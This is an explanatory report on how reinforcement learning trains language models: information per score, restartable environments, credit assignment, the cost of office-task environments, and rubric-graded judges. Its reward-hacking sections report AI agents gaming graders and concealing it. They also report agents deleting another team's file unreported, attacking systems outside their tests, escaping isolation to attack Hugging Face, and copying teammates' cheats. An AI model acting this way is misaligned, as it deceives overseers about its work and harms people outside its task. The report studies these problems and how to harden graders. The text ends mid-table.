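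Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pretraining text. Most text is fairly predictable, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail score gives at most 1 bit for an entire attempt, however long it is.

| Kind of training | Tokens per score | Maximum information per token |
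|---|---|---|
| Most of pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long mathematical reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

On these figures, pretraining offers 30,000 times as much information per token as the mathematics training and 3 million times as much as the software training. The million-token length is Ord's guess at what OpenAI's o3 used on software tasks that take people about an hour and a half. He says reinforcement learning yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. But he bases this on token counts, and GPUs take longer to write tokens than to read them, so the gap per hour could be wider than the gap per token.

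Even 1 bit is possible only when the model succeeds half the time. In an earlier post, Dwarkesh Patel gave the formula for a model with pass rate p:

information from one score = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate p of 1%, a score gives 0.08 bits on average, because failure is expected. Being shown the right answer would give −log₂ p, or 6.6 bits. Using a toy model, Hernandez (2025) calculated that K attempts at one prompt give at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total, or about 4 bits for a group of 16.

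Ord suggests that reinforcement learning works well despite these limits because its few bits are unusually useful. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He also notes that grading partial success can provide more than 1 bit. He thinks the main drawback is a loss of breadth. Pretraining taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics along with whatever developers had in mind, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches the tasks developers choose.

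The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a similar argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), and also compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning gives the model something to learn from every token. If information per token decided the result, it should easily beat reinforcement learning, but it usually does worse. Millidge's explanation is that most tokens in a successful attempt have little to do with the success, so learning to predict them drowns out the useful signal.

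That explanation is incomplete, because reinforcement learning also makes those irrelevant tokens more likely when an attempt succeeds. Its advantage may come from failed attempts. If a habit is equally common in successes and failures, training makes it more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. These effects roughly cancel, so training mainly reinforces whatever distinguishes the successes.

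Beren and Ord agree that the method can greatly improve a narrow skill. Beren also uses the shortage of bits to explain why the method needs a strong base model. Teaching a language from nothing, for example, would take far too many bits.

### Identical restarts and computer use

Dwarkesh returned to the subject in June 2026 and observed that AI had improved much more slowly at computer use (operating websites and applications as a person would) than at coding and mathematics. This didn't fit the simple rule, since the results of computer use are often easy to check. For example, an item was either ordered or not.

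He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts at once in a simulator that starts from the same state and responds the same way each time. To train a model to add a missing feature to a program, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the code. But a thousand agents can't practise buying things on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

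Methods such as GRPO train the model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the copies need to be identical for differences in score to come from the model's own actions. If one attempt succeeds and another fails because the item sold out in between, training reinforces whatever the first attempt did differently, although none of it mattered.

Karpathy's first two conditions already covered much of this, but Dwarkesh put more weight on them and used them to explain the delay in computer use. He also mentioned that pretraining data contains far less good visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Either could have slowed computer use even if restarts were easy.

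Developers can build copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail, though in mid-2026 this took a lot of human work. Dwarkesh expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can write accurate copies itself, a prediction that could separate these causes. If good copies became easy to make and computer use still lagged, the visual explanations would look stronger.

### Credit for early steps

Long tasks make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit for the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives typical lengths for several kinds of training task. A turn is one action by the model, such as running a command, plus the environment's response.

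| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problem | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Real software issue | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Task on a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

GRPO credits every token in an attempt equally, so if an agent picks the wrong file at turn 3 and fails, training can discourage the 60 turns of sensible work that followed. Averaging over many attempts corrects for this, but longer tasks generally need more attempts.

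Zhang first estimates that the signal for each action in a 100-turn task is about 100 times weaker than in a single-turn one, but later cautions that no such multiplier holds in general. The survey also cites an experiment in which agents trained on a single final score fell into repetitive, safe behaviour.

A more direct approach is to measure each step's effect. The developer saves the state of the environment before a step, runs several continuations from there, and counts how many succeed. Doing the same after the step gives

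credit for a step = success rate after it − success rate before it

If 6 of 8 continuations started just before the agent chooses a file succeed, but only 1 of 8 started just after, the choice lowered the chance of success by about 62 percentage points. Measuring every turn of a 100-turn attempt this way takes about 800 continuations. These average half the full length, so they take roughly as much computation as 400 complete attempts.

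This method also works only if the developer can restart a task from the middle. That is fairly easy with a copied code repository and usually impossible on a live website. A task that can't be restarted is therefore harder for a model to practise and learn from.

Other methods estimate each turn's credit with less computation. One in Zhang's survey, SWEET-RL, trains a separate model to judge each turn using information hidden from the agent, such as the correct answer. Another, CARL, updates the model only at turns where it was most uncertain about what to do. In its developers' tests, CARL performed as well as training on every turn, with 72% fewer updates.

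*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to combine credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, weighting the two by how improbable the model's response was at that step. The method had the highest average success rate among those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. But according to Zhang, attempts at those tasks take 5 to 20 turns, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that take 100.

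### Missing information and late results

An agent sees only part of its environment, such as the result of a database query but not the whole database. Zhang points out that an action can therefore look like a mistake when it was the best choice given the information available. A step that gathers information can also be useful when the attempt fails. Most methods for assigning credit don't distinguish these cases from bad decisions.

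More training data may not solve this. Zhang proves that when something hidden affects the outcome, the same record of text, actions and scores can be consistent with an action having either helped or hurt. Finding out which requires restoring the hidden state as well, or making assumptions about it.

Some tasks don't include all the information needed to do them. If only an employee knows which client a dinner was for, practicing on the receipts won't teach a model to work it out, and at best the model can learn to ask the employee.

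Delay causes a different problem. Dwarkesh notes that starting a business or running an election campaign may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can go back and try again with one action changed. Reed (2026) argues more generally that AI can become good at real-world problems only by encountering them in the world, one after another in real time. He expects this to limit progress even if AI automates AI research.

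A late score is also hard to use. Beren notes that reinforcement learning on language models works badly when the attempts come from an outdated version of the model. A year after an attempt, developers may have replaced the model several times. They could still use old results to train a model that predicts success, but its scores would be estimates that further training could exploit.

### A software bug, an expense report and a court case

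These properties can be compared across three tasks that people do at work:

| Property | Fixing a software bug | Filing an expense report | Winning a court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | A program runs the tests | A program compares the form with a correct one, but some claims need judgement | The verdict is clear, but it also depends on the facts, the judge and the other side |
| Restarting | Copy the code and its environment | Build a copy of the company's expense system | Impossible with a real case |
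| Length | Usually tens of actions | Usually tens of actions | Many decisions over months |
| Information | Mostly in the code and bug report | Receipts are visible, but the reason for a purchase may not be | The other side's plans and some evidence are hidden |
| Delay | Minutes | Seconds in a copy, days or weeks in a real company | Often a year or more |

If one attempt at the bug takes ten minutes, a single copy of the environment allows 144 attempts a day, and a thousand copies allow 144,000. By contrast, a court case that lasts a year gives one outcome.

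The difference becomes clearer when a developer tests whether a new approach works better. To detect an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 55%, a standard statistical test needs about 1,560 attempts with each approach, or 3,120 in total. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The thousand copies could make that many attempts in four rounds, or 40 minutes. A law firm running 1,000 year-long cases at a time would need over three years, and its cases would all be different.

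The expense report falls in between, mostly because of the engineering it requires. Once a developer has built a copy of the expense system and written reports with known answers, a model can practise filling in the form almost as easily as it can practise fixing a bug. Judging whether an expensive dinner was reasonable is harder, because two managers may disagree.

Parts of the court case are also trainable. A program can check whether a cited judgment exists, and another model can score a draft against a list of written criteria, called a rubric. A model could become very good at these parts without anyone knowing how much they help win cases.

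### Whether checking depends on the task or the tools

Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem simple to grade, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as the known answer. Both kinds are useful for training, but when a user brings a new problem of the second kind, the model has no answer key to check its work against.

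Formal proof checking addresses the problem that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out of R1's training. An ordinary proof skips steps that human readers have to fill in, and they may miss an error. In a formal language such as Lean, a proof has to justify every step by fixed rules, so a program can check it. With this tool, the same theorem that took an expert days to verify can supply a pass-or-fail score.

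The checking program could contain a mistake. A slide in *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that provides test problems for automated theorem provers, recommends relying on a weak system that handles only small steps, which is easier to trust because it does so little.

But a formal checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematician intended, and judge whether the theorem was worth proving. Software tests have the same limitation. Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for one system, because they would make different choices about what matters. Tools can make checking faster and more reliable, but people still have to decide what to check.

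AI may also make more work checkable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI turns unstructured material into structured data, so more can be measured and then automated. They also expect AI's ability to do work to grow faster than people's ability to verify it. If so, people could have many automatic scores and still be unsure whether those scores measure what they want.

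Whether a task can be checked therefore depends on the available tools as well as the task itself, so it can change quickly. Long waits for results and the inability to restart a task are harder to overcome. Even with better checking tools, the long-term effects of a diet take years to observe. A simulated jury could give quick verdicts, but they would help only if they matched what real juries decide, and testing that would require real cases.

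### Whether the rule could turn out wrong

The rule could never fail if people called a task checkable only after AI had mastered it. This is a risk if tools can make almost any task more checkable. Wei's wording has a similar weakness. He says that AI will solve all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify, but his rule has no date, and any failure could be explained by calling the task impossible. His prediction about the next few years is easier to test.

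Computer use is an exception to the simplest version of the rule, since progress was slow even though many of its tasks were easy to check. Dwarkesh explained the slow progress with two further conditions, resetting and efficiency. These don't seem to have been added just to protect the rule, because Karpathy had listed them seven months earlier and the explanation also leads to a new prediction about accurate copies of websites.

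A rival explanation is that AI improves at whatever companies choose to train it on. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy himself saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Dubach's example is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to the data OpenAI trained the model on. Chess was equally easy to check before and after the jump, so checkability can't explain the timing.

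The two explanations are hard to separate because companies have good reason to choose tasks that are easy to check. They also choose tasks that customers will pay for, and coding meets both criteria. A fair test would score tasks on fixed properties before looking at AI's results, then compare tasks that had received similar amounts of training. A May 2026 study of US occupations began the first step, using eight dimensions.

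The theory would be in serious doubt if a model that occasionally succeeds at a checkable, repeatable task failed to improve with plenty of practice, or if hard-to-check work kept improving just as quickly without practice of its own. According to Dubach, Karpathy thinks that AI will eventually be able to automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order. On that view, an AI that became good at running a business would be a counterexample only if it did so before it could reliably file expense reports.

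## 2025 to 2026: turning office work into training environments

Companies now turn office jobs, such as filing an expense report, into practice material for AI. Barber and Denain described this trade for Epoch AI by early 2026, after interviewing 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Mathematics and code came first and still had the most practice tasks, but much of the growth was in what the industry calls enterprise workflows, such as updating customer records, making slides from a brief or summarising data in a spreadsheet. One founder said AI companies look for work that is valuable and quantifiable, and that office work fits perfectly. Mathematics tasks are easy to write, but another founder thought the skills learned from them carried over less well to other work.

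### One task, from prompt to score

One of the examples in the article is a pivot table, which condenses a long list of records into a short summary. Suppose a spreadsheet lists 5,000 sales, and the summary should show the total revenue for each of four regions. A developer can turn this into training as follows:

1. **Prompt.** An expert writes the request: "Create a pivot table showing revenue by region."
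2. **Environment.** Engineers build a working copy of a spreadsheet program and load the sales file. They usually package it in a container, a sealed bundle of software, so that a thousand attempts can start from the same state.
3. **Actions.** The developer decides what the model can do, such as click at a point on the screen or type text. After each action, the model receives the result, such as a new picture of the screen.
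4. **Grader.** When the model finishes, a program compares its table with a reference solution. The score is 1 if the four totals match and 0 if they don't.
5. **Difficulty check.** The developer has the current model attempt the task many times and counts the successes.

The same spreadsheet copy can support hundreds of other tasks with different data and requests. A coding environment more often contains a single task, because setting up another software project takes little work.

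Another advantage of code is that public software projects already contain problems, solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks drawn from 450,000 proposed code changes. To qualify, a change had to make at least one failing test pass without breaking anything that had worked. This and some other filters left 21,336 tasks, about one in 21 of the proposed changes. A language model wrote the installation instructions, so the whole process could run automatically. Another method, SWE-smith, plants new bugs in working code.

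Office work has no comparable public archive of requests, files and correct answers. Companies therefore hire accountants, lawyers and doctors to design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. According to Barber and Denain, finding experts is easier than managing them. One researcher said it was hard to ensure that contractors don't just have a language model do the work.

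Poor copies of real software are also a problem. One researcher complained that people often have AI generate a buggy imitation of a website, which is useless for training. A model could learn to work around bugs that the real program doesn't have. Companies such as Salesforce and Slack know their products' unusual cases, so they are natural partners for building accurate copies. Google owns many of the programs that others have to imitate, and Kourabi and Patel report that it has made products such as Gmail harder to copy by limiting automated access.

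### Choosing how hard the tasks should be

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so developers need tasks that it sometimes gets right. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

These rules leave a lot to luck. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no successes in 64 attempts, and an 8% chance in 128. If there are no successes, the cause could be bad luck, a task that is too hard for now, or a task that nobody could do, perhaps because someone left the region column out of the sales file. A developer can check whether the task is possible by having another expert try it without seeing the answer.

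A good set of tasks also needs a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, since the model may become able to solve the hardest ones later in training. Another wanted tasks that share skills, so that practice on one helps with the others.

Once a task's pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop it for harder ones, where the same compute may teach the model more. The easier task could still teach it something, since a group of eight attempts at a 70% pass rate has a 94% chance of containing both successes and failures, but there is less left to gain. A model that gets three in ten pivot tables wrong isn't reliable enough for office work, so it has to improve through harder tasks that include the same skill.

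### What a thousand tasks cost

The people interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel report that simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

The compute to train on a task may cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated it this way:

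500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

If 200 tasks share each environment, a set of 1,000 office tasks needs five environments, and the budget looks like this:

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 tasks | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Compute at $2,400 per task | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total before environments | $2.6 million | $4.4 million |
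| Five environments | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $2.7 million | $5.9 million |

The estimate of $2,400 in compute per task is uncertain. It came from the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments and benefits if customers expect to pay a lot. It was also a forecast for a year ahead. At the time, in August 2025, they thought an attempt took about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 per task. The price of $15 per million tokens is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, and a developer's own cost could be lower. The founders took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero's training used only 16 per question, which would reduce the estimate to $600. But 16 attempts are too few for many tasks with a 2% pass rate.

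Erdil and colleagues argued from their estimate that AI companies should pay for better tasks, because a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. Suppose 40% of $200 tasks are faulty, compared with 10% of $700 tasks. If compute is $2,400 per task, each working task costs about $4,330 with the cheap tasks and $3,440 with the expensive ones. If compute is $480, the cheap tasks cost less, at about $1,130 per working task compared with $1,310. Expensive tasks therefore become a better buy as attempts get longer and use more compute. The founders predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, more than most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard some months later.

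Two founders independently said that exclusive deals, which keep a task away from competitors, cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

Even so, these tasks take a small part of the largest companies' budgets. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was around $19 billion. The main obstacle was making many more tasks without lowering their quality, and one founder said this was what kept their company's revenue from growing.

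### Recordings of real work

Everyday office work can provide training tasks that experts would otherwise have to invent. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) points to growing efforts to collect data in workplaces and cites a report that OpenAI expects AI to train on recordings of how professionals do everyday work on their devices. According to Kourabi and Patel, data from people using the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf already lets the tools' makers train competitive models without a large AI company's resources.

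A recording of an analyst making a pivot table would show each click and keystroke, and a developer could immediately fine-tune a model to imitate them. If the recording also included the original file, the developer could build a reinforcement learning task, with the file as the starting point and the finished table as the reference solution.

But the recording doesn't show which details matter. The analyst may have sorted the regions alphabetically out of habit, and a grader that required an exact match would reject a good table in another order. The recording may also leave out the reason for a choice. If a manager had asked by phone to exclude returned goods, that instruction would be missing from the file the model receives. An expert would have to find these gaps and repair the task, so recordings reduce the work of inventing tasks more than the work of grading them.

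This may be one reason developers also use successful attempts for fine-tuning. Barber and Denain note that fine-tuning can use a single good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different results and a reliable way to tell them apart. A founder said companies behind the leaders tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

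### Which trainable tasks are worth training

A company could probably build an environment for almost any routine computer task. Whether it should depends on how often people will use the result. Training pays when

N × (h − a − v) > F

N is the number of times people will use AI for the task, h is the cost of a person doing it once, a is the cost of running the AI, and v is the cost of checking its work. F is the fixed cost of building the environment and training the model. The checking cost matters because, as Catalini and colleagues argue, cheap AI output isn't enough if people can't afford to verify it.

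Suppose it costs $4 million to train a model on a family of spreadsheet tasks. Each use replaces $6 of a person's time, costs $0.50 to run and takes $1.50 of someone's time to check, so it saves $4. The training pays for itself after a million uses. A firm that does 5,000 of these tasks a year would need 200 years to recover the money, but an AI company with a million customers could recover it if each customer used the model once. Now suppose a specialised insurance form is just as easy to grade and a model learns it just as quickly, but people fill it in only 2,000 times a year worldwide. Even with a saving of $100 each time, a $4 million investment would take 20 years to recover.

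Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, studied this effect in computer vision, where developers often train or fine-tune a model for each task. They estimated training and running costs for different tasks and set up their model with 2023 data on US firms. Differences in scale accounted for about 63% of the variation in AI's relative advantage across tasks. The share was about three quarters in the March 2026 draft, so it depends on the modelling. The researchers project that by 2035 computer vision will reach 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers. The adopters would be mostly large firms, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

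The 63% may not apply to office work, because a general language model spreads its cost over more tasks than a specialised vision model does. If practice on one spreadsheet task helps with many others, the fixed cost of adding another falls. But a task that shares few skills with the rest still needs its own investment. In *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality*, Auriel therefore advises people who build training tasks to find out how many workers do a job and what takes up their time.

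### Work that trains its replacement

Farboodi and colleagues add another reason why common tasks get ahead, which is that doing a task produces data about it. In their simplest model, the data for task i grows with the amount of work done:

Dᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(0) + total output of task i up to time t

AI's productivity at the task is then

fᵢ × Dᵢ^η

where η is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. With η = 0.5, AI needs four times as much data to become twice as productive. The factor fᵢ can represent how quickly useful data builds up as people do the work. The economists suggest that it is higher for tasks that are easy to check and lower for long tasks that give few scores. If f is half as large for one task as for another, the first needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity.

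In the economists' model, people's productivity stays fixed, so a task passes to AI when AI can do it more cheaply. Workers' output supplies the data that will train their replacement until then, and AI's output adds more afterwards. A task that AI can't do at all poses what they call a "cold start" problem, which companies solve by hiring experts to create the first data. The economists expect this to be temporary.

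In a fuller version, data from one task also helps with others. AI can then quickly automate a core of closely related tasks with plenty of data, while spreading slowly to tasks with weaker links to the core. In both versions, the last tasks take a long time to automate. If the total stock of capital stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, a share that halves each time the elapsed time doubles might be 20% after ten years, 10% after 20 and 5% after 40. People keep doing these tasks because AI is too expensive to use for them, even where it is capable enough.

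The model is a theory of how automation could spread, and the paper doesn't test it against measured progress. It also assumes that data never loses its value, whereas a practice task does once an AI system has mastered it. Ordinary work doesn't always produce a result that a program can grade. Software projects often do, because programmers write tests and keep a history of every change. This probably helped AI improve faster at coding than at other work before AI companies began to pay for custom environments.

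### When a model earns the score without doing the work

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named reward hacking, or earning the score without doing the intended work, as a top concern. For example, if the developer of a coding task leaves the project's later history in the environment, the model can look up the fix. In the pivot table task, a model could add up the sales elsewhere and type the four totals into the sheet. A grader that compares only the totals would accept them, but the table wouldn't update when someone added a sale.

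Hard tasks are especially vulnerable. If a model solves a task honestly in a share p of its attempts and cheats successfully in a share q, then

share of rewarded attempts that cheated = q / (p + q)

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a task earn a reward by cheating. If the model solves the task honestly half the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts cheated. If it solves the task honestly only 2% of the time, a third of them did. GRPO gives a cheating attempt the same credit as an honest one with the same score, so cheating becomes more common and its share of the rewarded attempts can grow.

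The difficulty check can make this worse. A task that can only be passed through a loophole may show a pass rate of 2%, and the developer would mistake it for a hard but useful task. Models look for ways around impossible tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, describes a task that had no proper solution because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems.

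### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the results, including those that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports, were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
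|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures have large margins of error. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Models from the same company also differ a great deal, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating.

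Gray Swan's rates include other behavior besides fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent met the stated goal, but in a way nobody would have accepted. Because the rates include cases like this and describe how models behave after training, they can't show how often models exploited graders during training.

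AISI found less variation in its cybersecurity tests. It counted cheating attempts in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs, or 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models tested, at 7.8%. Cheating included searching the internet for existing solutions and attacking systems outside the task. AISI warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that such behaviour can make a model look more capable than it is.

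Whether agents cheat may also depend on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Developers who train agents in teams may have to remove cheating attempts from the shared record as well as refuse to reward them.

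In an extreme case in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer, according to Faisal. The agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent evaluator METR, collects 44 cases of agents acting clearly against users' intentions. These cases don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it extends beyond one company's tests.

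### Making graders harder to fool

A developer can make the pivot table grader much more reliable with a few extra checks. After the model finishes, the grader can change one sale, refresh the table and check whether the right total changes. It can confirm that the model left the original data intact. It can also repeat the test with a different file, so that the model can't pass by typing in remembered numbers. The developer should keep the reference solution and the grading program where the model can't read or edit them.

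Stricter checks can also reject good work. If the grader requires the table to start in a particular cell, it will fail a correct table placed elsewhere, and training will teach the model a pointless rule. Developers can look for both kinds of error by running the grader on examples they already know to be good or bad.

People rarely think of every loophole in advance, so developers also have models search for them, as Cognition did with earlier versions of SWE-2. A person can then read some of the highest-scoring attempts, close any loopholes and run the model again. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough. Models in AISI's tests reportedly didn't always admit it, and reading their chains of thought also missed some cases. AISI manually reviews the results of the capability tests it publishes.

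These efforts seem to have helped. Models got better at avoiding reward hacking in the year to early 2026, although preventing it remained a top priority for people who built environments. The gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's tests suggests that some developers still have much more to do.

### The parts of a job that nobody scores

A model learns only what the grader measures, even if the grader can't be fooled. A good analyst making the pivot table might notice that 300 of the 5,000 sales have no region, or that one region reported its revenue in another currency. The analyst would tell the manager before handing it over. If the grader compares only the four totals with a reference solution, an attempt with this warning gets the same score as one without it.

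Training could even discourage the warning, making the model more efficient at the task as written but slightly worse at the job. Cognition subtracted a small amount from the score for the cost of each attempt, and writing a warning takes extra tokens. If two attempts had the same correct totals, the one without a warning about the missing regions would score slightly higher.

The same thing can happen in coding, where some programs that pass the same tests are much better designed than others. A test can also hide the problem if it measures the same thing as the training. NIST (2025), the US standards body, similarly says that loopholes can mean a test isn't measuring what its makers think it is.

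Developers can extend a grader once they know what it misses. For example, they could remove regions from some of the files and reward the model for reporting the gaps. But someone has to think of each addition and pay an expert to write it, and a model rewarded for every warning may start to give useless ones. Office training will therefore probably improve a model's ability to produce work that a program can compare with an answer sooner than it improves the model's judgement about whether a request makes sense. To reward that judgement, developers need a grader that can read the work and assess its quality.

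## 2025 to 2026: rewards for work without a checkable answer

When work has no answer key, another language model, called a judge, usually grades it. A developer can prompt the judge to rate a memo from 1 to 10, but that prompt doesn't specify what a good memo contains. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given the judge a rubric with criteria for the specific task.

### How a rubric becomes a score

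Suppose a bank wants a memo on whether a borrower has broken a loan condition. The borrower's debt may not exceed 4 times its yearly earnings. It owes $84 million and earned $20 million, a ratio of 4.2. But the loan contract lets it add back a one-off cost of $2 million, which lowers the ratio to 3.8. A judge checks three attempts against five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
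|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ratio as 3.8, adding back the one-off cost | 1.0 | met | not met | met |
| Concludes that the borrower is within the limit | 1.0 | met | not met | met |
| Avoids presenting 4.2 as the ratio that counts | 0.9 | met | not met | met |
| Warns that a 5% fall in earnings would break the limit | 0.7 | not met | not met | met |
| States the conclusion in the first paragraph | 0.3 | not met | met | not met |
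| **Score** | | **0.74** | **0.08** | **0.92** |

The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Memo A earns 2.9 out of 3.9, or 0.74.

GRPO then compares the three scores with their average, 0.58. Training makes memo B less likely and reinforces memo C about twice as strongly as memo A. Checking only the conclusion would have given A and C the same score, so the model would have learned nothing about the warning. Ordinary training on checked answers is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion.

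However, weights can be misleading. The first three criteria all test whether the memo adds back the one-off cost, so a memo that fails to do this loses 74% of the score.

The wording of a criterion also affects which answers it accepts. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) gives an example from a memo to a company's board. A complete memo had to separate what the board could approve immediately from what lawyers still had to clear. A criterion that required the phrase "sole forecast basis" and a fixed order would reject two of three complete answers. One that required only a useful forecast update would accept three incomplete answers. Paper Instruments instead named the decisions the memo had to separate and left the phrasing open.

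### Rubrics in medicine and science

The weights in the loan example come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the data company Scale AI. It gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

The researchers collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. For each question, OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B then made 16 attempts at each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the model.

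Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using the rubrics. In one, the judge ticked off each criterion and a program added up the weights, as in the loan example. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of 10. The single mark worked better overall, although a weighted sum makes it easier to see why an attempt scored as it did. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than using rubrics written for each question.

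The best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond over training on a judge's score without a rubric. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

A smaller experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
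| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the judge's mark alone by 12 points, but simply showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than showing the judge the answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from expert knowledge in the reference answers, and a model could turn that knowledge into criteria about as well as people could.

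GPT-4o-mini also judged the final HealthBench tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that it scores highly. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice, and the gain there was smaller.

Rubrics can also improve training on problems that do have answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports a study in which combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

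### Training the judge to reason

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the judge, provided they know which verdicts are right. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, found a way to arrange this at Meta, even for requests with no correct answer:

1. Take a real user request and a good answer to it.
2. Have a model alter the request and answer the altered version. This should be a worse answer to the original request.
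3. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and have it reason before choosing the better one.
4. Reward the judge only if it chooses correctly both times.

The last rule addresses position bias, in which a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on 22,000 pairs, 5,000 of them from mathematics. The results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters were:

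| Test of the judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
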